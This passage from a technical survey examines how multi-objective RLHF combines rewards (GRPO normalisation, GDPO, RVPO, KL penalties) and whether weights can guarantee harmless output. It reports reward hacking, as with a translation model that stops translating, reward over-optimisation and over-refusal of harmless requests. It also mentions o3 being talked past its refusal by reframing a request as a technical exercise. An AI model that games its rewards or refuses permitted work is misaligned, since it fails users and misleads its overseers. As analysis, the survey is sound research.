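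Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives*, prove that the best model for a weighted sum need not be any average of the single-reward models. They combine the models' predictions instead, choosing the next token s that maximises

π₁(s)^w₁ × π₂(s)^w₂

This rule also follows from the KL-penalised solution. If each model is optimal for its own reward and the weights sum to 1, multiplying the models' probabilities for a complete response in this way gives the solution for the weighted sum of the rewards, which is proportional to π₀ × exp((w₁r₁ + w₂r₂)/β). Applying the rule one token at a time only approximates this solution.

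For example, suppose a model trained for helpfulness begins its answer with "Sure" 80% of the time and "Sorry" 20%, while one trained for harmlessness begins with "Sure" 10% of the time and "Sorry" 90%. With equal weights, "Sure" scores 0.28 and "Sorry" scores 0.42. "Sure" scores higher only when the helpfulness model's weight is above about 0.61.

Shi and colleagues trained three versions of Llama-2-7B, one each for helpfulness, harmlessness and humour. With equal weights, combining the models' predictions earned 12.8% more reward overall than averaging their parameters. Combining predictions did worse than weighted-sum RLHF at balancing harmlessness and humour, and it requires running every model at once.

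Other methods need only one language model when generating text. *DeAL* (2024) uses separate reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness to guide the search for a response. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* leaves the language model unchanged and trades off reward against cost during generation. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) trains a single model that receives the weights with the prompt, so a user can change the trade-off without further training.

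### How normalisation changes the weights

Much recent work uses group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which does not need PPO's separate critic network. For each prompt, the model generates a group of responses, and the method compares each response's reward with those of the others:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes responses with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. When there are several rewards, developers have often added them up and then normalised the total.

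*MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) shows that this favours whichever reward varies most. If the rewards are uncorrelated and the group is large, each reward's correlation with the advantage is the reward's standard deviation divided by that of the total reward. If two rewards have standard deviations of 1 and 5, the total has a standard deviation of √26, or about 5.1, so the correlations are 0.20 and 0.98, although both rewards have a nominal weight of 1.

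MO-GRPO normalises each reward before adding them, which makes both correlations 0.71. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) does the same, then standardises the total across the whole training batch so that adding rewards does not enlarge the updates. It applies the designer's weights after normalising each reward. The effective weight on the original reward is therefore the designer's weight divided by the reward's standard deviation within the group, which changes from one prompt to the next.

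Suppose a harmful response has a reward of −1 and a harmless one a reward of 0, and the designer gives this reward a weight of 1. For a group of eight responses:

| Harmful responses | Standard deviation | Effective weight | Advantage of a harmful response | Advantage of a harmless response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | none | – | 0 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 3.0 | −2.65 | 0.38 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 2.0 | −1.00 | 1.00 |
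| 7 | 0.33 | 3.0 | −0.38 | 2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | none | 0 | – |

A harmful response in a mostly harmless group therefore has a much larger negative advantage than one in a mostly harmful group. *What to Edit Next* (2026), which trains a model to suggest image edits, notes that a reward contributes zero when all eight scores are equal. The harm reward therefore has no effect if all eight responses are equally harmful. Adding the rewards before normalising doesn't help, because subtracting the group mean still removes any reward that is the same for every response.

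Normalising each reward separately also cancels its scale. If a designer changed the penalty for harm from 1 to 100, the effective weights in the table would become 100 times smaller, so the advantages would stay the same. To give harm more influence, the designer has to apply the weight after normalisation.

Liu and colleagues point out another problem with adding the rewards first. Suppose the model generates two responses and there are two rewards, each 0 or 1. If one response totals 0, the advantages are −0.71 and 0.71 whether the other totals 1 or 2, so satisfying both criteria counts no more than satisfying one. With GDPO, when the other response satisfies both, the advantages are −1.41 and 1.41 before the batch step.

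But the paper overstates the benefit in another example. Three responses have rewards of 1, 1 and 0 on one criterion and 0, 0 and 1 on the other, so each has a total of 1. The paper claims that GDPO gives these responses non-zero advantages. With equal weights, though, the two normalised rewards for each response are exact opposites and add up to zero.

### Translation that stops being translation

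Ichihara and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct to translate English into Chinese, with one reward for accuracy and another for readability. They also tested Dr. GRPO, which does not divide by the standard deviation of the rewards. They then repeated the experiment with a readability reward that heavily penalized text that was not Chinese. They used GPT-4o-mini to compare the translations with those of the original model.

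| Training method | Output not in Chinese | Win rate against the original | Output not in Chinese, with penalty | Win rate, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 14.7% | 50.0% | 14.7% | 50.0% |
| GRPO | 68.7% | 33.2% | 1.2% | 71.5% |
| Dr. GRPO | 70.7% | 28.3% | 1.2% | 69.6% |
| MO-GRPO | 5.6% | 71.7% | 0.6% | 74.0% |

Without the penalty, the model could score well on readability without translating at all. MO-GRPO largely prevented this, but so did adding the penalty to ordinary GRPO, which then had almost the same win rate as MO-GRPO. Normalisation can limit the damage from a badly written reward, but correcting the reward was about as effective here.

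In a separate test on Japanese, using a fixed scale for each reward, estimated in advance, worked nearly as well as normalising within each group. A fixed scale also keeps the effective weights constant across prompts, but Ichihara and colleagues warn that using one can make training unstable when new data have different statistics.

Giving conflicting rewards equal influence can also prevent learning. In a general instruction-following test, one reward model tended to favour long answers, while a second reward favoured answers close to a reference length. After training with MO-GRPO, both scores were almost the same as the original Qwen model's. Ichihara and colleagues regard this as the best outcome when both rewards matter, but acknowledge that equal weights may be unsuitable when objectives differ in priority, such as safety and style.

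### When one reward is easier to earn

Weights can also fail when one objective is easier than another. Liu and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1-7B on 40,000 competition-level mathematics problems, with one reward for a correct answer and another for using at most 4,000 tokens. On the AIME, a difficult mathematics contest, reducing the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 hardly changed how often answers exceeded the limit. Only a weight of 0.25 clearly made overlong answers more common.

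They then gave the length reward only to correct answers. A short wrong answer now earns nothing, so it can no longer beat a long correct one whatever the positive weights are. On the AIME, with equal weights, the results were:

| Training | Correct answers | Answers over 4,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| GRPO | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| GDPO | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| GRPO, length reward only if correct | 53.3% | 29.2% |
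| GDPO, length reward only if correct | 57.7% | 12.3% |

Changing the reward raised accuracy by 3.1 points with GRPO and 4.6 with GDPO. These differences are small because the contest has only 30 problems. However, GDPO with the changed reward was also more accurate than GRPO with the same reward on all four other benchmarks. A designer could use the same idea to reward helpfulness only when a response is harmless, although this would require a reliable test for harm.

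### Weights that change during training

In *RVPO*, Montero, Jurczyk and Dhingra (2026) argue that averaging rewards lets excellent performance on one objective hide a failure on another. Their method approximately subtracts a penalty for the variance between the rewards. A response that scores 3 for correctness and −1 for safety has the same average as one that scores 1 on both, but its variance is 4 instead of 0. With a penalty of 0.1 times the variance, the first response scores 0.6 and the second scores 1. On HealthBench, a test of medical answers, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 0.254 with this method and 0.207 with GDPO, averaged over five training runs.

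Other methods adjust the weights automatically. *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026) includes a procedure that resets them according to how large each objective's gradient is and how quickly its loss is changing. *APEX* (2026), which is designed for models that combine images and text, also accounts for conflicts between objectives and how much each can still improve. It normalises the weighted total again so that changing the weights does not alter the size of the updates. These rules can keep an objective from being neglected, but they base its weight on its role in training, which may have little to do with its moral importance.

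### What developers have disclosed

GDPO comes from NVIDIA and RVPO from Apple, and both papers include their formulas for combining rewards. The experiments use openly available models from other developers, so they do not show how NVIDIA or Apple trains its own products.

Liu and colleagues report that DeepSeek-V3.2 uses a version of GRPO that does not divide by the standard deviation, which makes each reward's influence depend on its scale. They tested this change by training Qwen2.5-1.5B to call software tools, with one reward for correct calls and another for the required format. None of its outputs had the right format, compared with 76% under ordinary GRPO and 81% under GDPO. The test used a small model on one task, so DeepSeek's much larger model need not have the same problem.

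In discussing older systems, Dai and colleagues note that OpenAI's GPT-4 report and a 2022 Anthropic paper describe RLHF with prompts designed to provoke harmful answers. They also cite Meta's Llama 2 as an example of combining separate reward models using weights that developers must adjust by hand.

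## Whether the weight guarantee holds for language models

Developers already train language models on weighted sums of rewards, which raises the question of whether a large enough weight on harmlessness would guarantee harmless responses. The embedding theorem gives such a guarantee for the optimal policies of a finite MDP. We found no test of it on a language model, although one may exist, so the answer has to come from the mathematics and related experiments.

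### The assumptions one by one

The theorem requires a finite number of deterministic policies, and language models technically meet this condition. With 100,000 possible tokens and a limit of 1,000 tokens per response, a model can write about 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ different responses to a prompt. But learned scores can differ by tiny amounts, and a tiny difference in ethical scores can require an enormous weight, as in the example of the two crossings.

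The ethical reward must also be exact, whereas a reward model only estimates people's judgements.

With several ethical rewards, the guarantee requires a policy that is best on all of them at once. If a chatbot is scored separately on honesty and kindness, and a user asks for its opinion of a poor poem, the most honest reply is unlikely to be the kindest. A developer can avoid this problem by using a single ethical score, as Neufeld did, or by ranking the scores. But helpfulness would then only decide between replies that tie on the ethical scores, and learned scores hardly ever tie, so it would have no influence. The same happens whenever a finely graded value ranks first.

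The split between task and ethics is doubtful for language models. *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* (2026), which discusses the Barcelona group's papers, observes that most reinforcement learning work on value alignment has an agent maximise a non-moral reward under ethical constraints. Helpfulness is not clearly non-moral, because an unhelpful answer can do harm, for example when someone asks how to treat a burn.

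Next, the learner has to reach the optimum. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a model in RLHF learns from its own changing output, which makes unstable training a central concern. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (Kim and Kumar, 2026) gives an example. Kim and Kumar wanted a small model to consider harmful readings of a prompt in its reasoning but still answer safely, so they rewarded harmful reasoning and safe answers separately. When they applied the sum of the two rewards to every token, the reasoning became more harmful than necessary, even on harmless prompts, and answers to those prompts became less helpful. Training became stable when they applied each reward only to the part of the text it concerned. The objective was the same in both cases, so choosing a suitable one was not enough to produce the intended behavior.

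Finally, the environment must stay fixed, but users keep writing new prompts, and some look for wording that gets past the training. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) report that OpenAI's model o3 gave detailed instructions for igniting a pyrotechnic charge from a distance when the request read like a technical exercise, but refused a more suspiciously worded request for the same information.

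### Why the KL penalty breaks the guarantee

The theorem also requires a fixed reward for each action in each state. The KL penalty in RLHF has no fixed value, because it depends on how often the model gives a response. The proof relies on some deterministic policy being optimal, which is generally false with this penalty.

For one prompt, let R(y) = r_task(y) + w × r_ethical(y) be the weighted reward of a response y, and let π₀ be the starting model. The optimal model has the same form as in ordinary RLHF, which follows in four steps:

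1. Training maximises the average of R(y) − β log(π(y)/π₀(y)) over the responses that the model π gives.
2. Define π*(y) = π₀(y) × exp(R(y)/β) / Z, where Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. Rearranged, this is R(y) = β log Z + β log(π*(y)/π₀(y)).
3. Substituting this for R(y) turns the objective into β log Z − β × KL(π‖π*).
4. The KL divergence is zero when π equals π* and positive otherwise, so π* is the only optimal model.

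The exponential of a finite number is never zero, so if the starting model can produce a violating response, the optimal model can too, whatever finite weight the designer chooses.

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak and Perez, 2022) helps explain this result by treating the starting model as a prior belief and the reward as evidence. Finite evidence can make a possibility very unlikely, but it cannot rule out anything the prior allows.

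For example, a prompt might have two equally likely responses, one harmful and one harmless. The harmful one scores 1 point higher on task reward and 1 point lower on ethical reward. Without the KL penalty, any weight above 1 makes the harmless response the only optimal one. With the penalty, if w = 2 and β = 0.1, the harmful response scores 1 point lower overall, so its odds relative to the harmless one are exp(−1/0.1) = exp(−10), or about 0.000045. A chatbot that answered a million such prompts a day would give about 45 harmful responses a day.

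Dropping the penalty would restore the theorem's objective, but Korbak and Perez show that the language model would then collapse onto a very narrow set of responses. Even then, probabilities would not reach exactly zero in practice. Kim, Thonet and colleagues (2024), in *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models*, point out that standard fine-tuning never fully removes a sequence that the original model could produce, because the function that turns a model's scores into probabilities gives every token a positive probability. *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation* (2020) reports an earlier experiment that fine-tuned GPT-2 on texts containing the word "amazing". The result suggested that the model could approach 100% compliance only by memorising its training data.

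### The weight for a chosen violation rate

A designer can still choose a weight that keeps violations below a given rate. Suppose that violating responses to a prompt have a total starting probability p, gain at most a points of task reward over any permitted response, and fall short of every permitted response by at least g points of ethical reward. Under the optimal model, the odds of a violation are then at most

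p/(1 − p) × exp((a − wg)/β)

To keep the violation rate at or below δ, it is enough that

w ≥ [a + β × ln(p/(1 − p)) + β × ln((1 − δ)/δ)] / g

As β shrinks towards zero, the right-hand side approaches a/g, the ratio of gain to gap in the original proof. The other two terms are the price of the KL penalty. In the example, a = 1, g = 1 and p = 0.5, which gives these weights:

| Highest acceptable rate of harmful responses | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.001 |
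|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 4.45 | 1.69 | 1.007 |
| 1 in a million | 7.91 | 2.38 | 1.014 |
| 1 in a billion | 11.36 | 3.07 | 1.021 |

Each thousandfold reduction in the violation rate requires the same additional weight, so very low rates are practical if the rewards are correct. Milder violations need more weight. If the ethical gap were 0.1 instead of 1, a rate of one in a million at β = 0.1 would need a weight of 23.8. The designer also has to choose a weight large enough for the prompt that needs the most, because a, g and p vary between prompts.

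The KL penalty may be a minor obstacle in some training runs. Kim and Kumar used a coefficient of 0.001, although their method also rescales the rewards, so their value is not directly comparable with those in the last column. With β = 0.001 and w = 2, the harmful response in the example would have odds of exp(−1000), far below anything training could achieve. A model that gives a harmful response once in a million attempts has about a 90% chance of never giving it in 100,000 training samples, in which case it is never penalized for it. When β is this small, incomplete learning and errors in the reward probably matter more than the KL penalty.

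### Pushing on the errors of a learned reward

The bound assumes that the ethical score is correct. If the reward model scores a response e points too high, the optimal model's odds of producing it rather than a correctly scored response are exp(we/β) times what they should be. With w = 2 and β = 0.1, an error of 0.5 multiplies those odds by about 22,000. Doubling the ethical weight w squares that factor.

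In the example with two responses, overrating the harmful one by 0.5 halves the ethical gap, and at w = 2 the two responses become equally likely. A larger weight would still make the harmful response less likely. But if the error exceeds 1 point, the harmful response has the higher ethical score, and every increase in the weight makes it more likely.

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) illustrates how an error in a learned reward can stay hidden at first. A model gives three responses with probabilities of 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02, and their true acceptability is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The learned reward is 0.6 times acceptability plus 0.4 times a misleading feature. Suppose that only the third response has this feature, with a score of 1. The rewards are 0.54, 0.36 and 0.64. As β decreases, average acceptability rises from 0.74 to 0.82 at β = 0.1, then falls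 to 0.47 at β = 0.02, where the third response has become the most common.

Researchers call this over-optimisation, and it also happens with real reward models. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports it in RLHF, in direct training on preferences, and in methods that only select among a model's responses.

More preference data helps, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of human judges and trained smaller reward models on 600 to 300,000 of its comparisons. They then measured how much true reward a designer could gain by optimising against the smaller models. In their theory, the gain grows roughly as

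√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence from the starting model. Divergence beyond about log M brings no further benefit and risks over-optimisation. Five hundred times as many comparisons, the range of the experiment, roughly doubles log M, and so raises the greatest possible gain by only about 40%.

The predicted dependence on M fitted the measured peaks closely, with R² between 0.97 and 0.99 when the labels had no noise. With noisy labels the fit was slightly looser, and for the smallest reward model, growth in proportion to log M fitted about equally well. Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted responses that a fixed model had already written, so they did not test a trained policy, and they used a model rather than a person as the judge. If the result carries over, it limits how high the ethical weight can be set, because raising the weight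 usually moves the model further from its starting point and the data can support only a limited amount of movement.

The KL penalty gives some protection against these errors. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that this protection depends on how often a reward model makes very large errors. If errors become rare quickly enough as they grow, optimal policies under a weaker penalty can reach arbitrarily high true utility. Otherwise, some policies obtain arbitrarily high reward while being no better than the starting model. Large errors appeared to be rare enough in the reward models that Kwa and colleagues measured, but they warn that this may not hold for future sources of reward.

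### Over-refusal

A large weight on harmlessness can also make a model refuse harmless requests, because refusing is usually a safe way to score well on harmlessness. Suppose a helpful answer to such a request scores 1 point more than a refusal for helpfulness, but the reward model mistakenly deducts 0.1 points for harm. Any weight above 10 then favours the refusal. At the weight of 23.8 needed for mild violations in the earlier example, an optimal model would give the helpful answer about once in a million attempts. Because the reward model gives this answer the same harm score as a mild violation, any weight large enough to suppress mild violations also suppresses the answer.

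*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) finds a similar confusion in trained models. They are more likely to refuse a harmless request if its meaning is close to the cues they learned to associate with refusing.

The trade-off can be severe. In *Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention* (2025), one defence let only 5.46% of attacks succeed, but models using it refused an average of 75.96% of harmless requests across three benchmarks. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026) increased refusal by changing a model's internal activations, without retraining. Stronger changes made the model refuse more of both harmful and harmless prompts. The gap between the two refusal rates was largest at intermediate strengths and closed as the strength increased further.

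Across different models, the two failures are much less closely linked. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, tested 21 openly available models and found almost no correlation between how often a model refused harmless prompts and how often it gave unsafe responses to toxic ones (r = −0.032). On OR-Bench, a set of prompts near the boundary, five of the models had these rates:

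| Model | Refusals of harmless prompts | Unsafe responses to toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |
| Falcon-3-7B | 9.47% | 0.00% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26% | 29.71% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.70% | 11.70% |

Airavata does badly on both measures and Qwen does well on both, so a model can be safe without refusing many harmless prompts. But these models differ in much more than the weight on safety, so the comparison does not show what a larger weight would do to any one of them. Language models judged the responses, and Al Hasan and Biswas found that different judges disagreed substantially about which were unsafe.

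OpenAI's method for GPT-5 multiplies scores for safety and helpfulness instead of taking a weighted sum. Yuan and colleagues score each response from 0 to 1 on both, so a clearly unsafe response gets zero however helpful it is. A refusal can still score well if it includes an explanation and a safe alternative. In a controlled comparison with training based on refusals, human reviewers rated 90% of the new model's responses safe, compared with 87% of the refusal-trained model's. They found the new model's response more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained model's in 30%.

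The embedding theorem does not apply to this reward, because it has no ethical weight. Multiplying the scores does not give safety strict priority either, since a fully helpful response with a safety score of 0.5 earns 0.5, while a perfectly safe response with a helpfulness score of 0.4 earns 0.4. Reviewers still rated about 10% of GPT-5's responses to these safety-related prompts unsafe, compared with 15% for o3, though GPT-5's failures were often less serious. On prompts about biological risks, an automated grader judged 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe responses to be moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's. The two models differ in many ways other than their safety training.

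### Where part of the guarantee carries over

The theorem is most useful when a language model chooses among only a few actions. *MoralReason* (2025) trains a model by reinforcement learning to pick from a finite set of actions in moral scenarios. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) calculates the best strategies for a selfish player and a moral player in a version of the prisoner's dilemma, then trains GPT-4o to imitate those strategies. Neither paper tests the theorem, but in settings this small a designer could list the options and calculate an ethical weight.

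The designer could then also stop the model from choosing at random and have it always take the most probable action. The model would avoid a violation whenever a permitted action is more probable. In the example with two responses, suppose the starting model gives the harmful one 99% of the time. At β = 0.1, any weight above 1 + 0.1 × ln 99, or about 1.46, makes the harmless response more probable, so an optimal model would never choose the harmful one, despite the KL penalty.

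Rules that a program can check allow a stronger guarantee for longer texts. Kim, Thonet and colleagues train a model to follow a rule as well as it can, then sample responses until one passes the check. Every response the user sees obeys the rule, even though the model may still generate some that break it. If half of the model's responses pass, the system needs two attempts on average.

This works well with a weighted sum. If all permitted responses have the same ethical reward, changing the weight scales their probabilities by the same factor. Discarding an optimal model's violations therefore leaves exactly the distribution that an infinite weight would produce. The finite weight only affects how many attempts the system needs to produce a permitted response.

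Blocking forbidden words as the model writes also guarantees their absence, but it distorts the rest of the text. Suppose a model writes "I like it" half of the time and otherwise begins "It is", followed by "bad" 90% of the time and "fine" 10%. Blocking "bad" makes half of all responses "It is fine". Sampling again from the start whenever "bad" appears makes this only 9%, which matches its share of the original model's permitted responses. For a standard such as harmlessness, though, the check would be a learned classifier, so the system would guarantee only that responses pass the classifier.

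Designers can also calculate a weight for a language model before training it. *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2024) presents a way to find the weight for a chosen improvement in average safety. The method samples responses from the starting model and scores them for helpfulness and safety. It then uses the formula for the optimal model to calculate how each weight would change the responses' probabilities, which gives the expected average safety score. Finding the right weight is a convex problem with one unknown per safety requirement. The language model then needs only one training run, unlike the agents in the Ethical Weight Finder's search.

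Huang and colleagues tested this on a 7-billion-parameter model, using 128 responses to each of 1,000 prompts. The predicted safety improvements matched the measured ones well across eight targets. Larger weights made the model safer and less helpful. However, the same learned model scored safety both for calculating the weight and for measuring the result, so this part of the experiment could not detect errors in those scores.

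They also prove that small errors in the reward models cause proportionally small shortfalls in safety. But they measure those errors on pairs of responses from the starting model, so errors on rare responses barely affect the result. If the safety model overrates one response in 10,000 by 1 point and scores the rest correctly, its typical error by this measure is only about 0.014. If the trained model favoured that response, its true safety would be almost a point below its score.

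As in Safe RLHF, the target is only an average, so a designer who needs a limit on violations has to count them separately. To be 95% confident that the violation rate on a given set of prompts is below one in a million, the designer would need about three million responses with no violations, and a reliable way to recognise violations.
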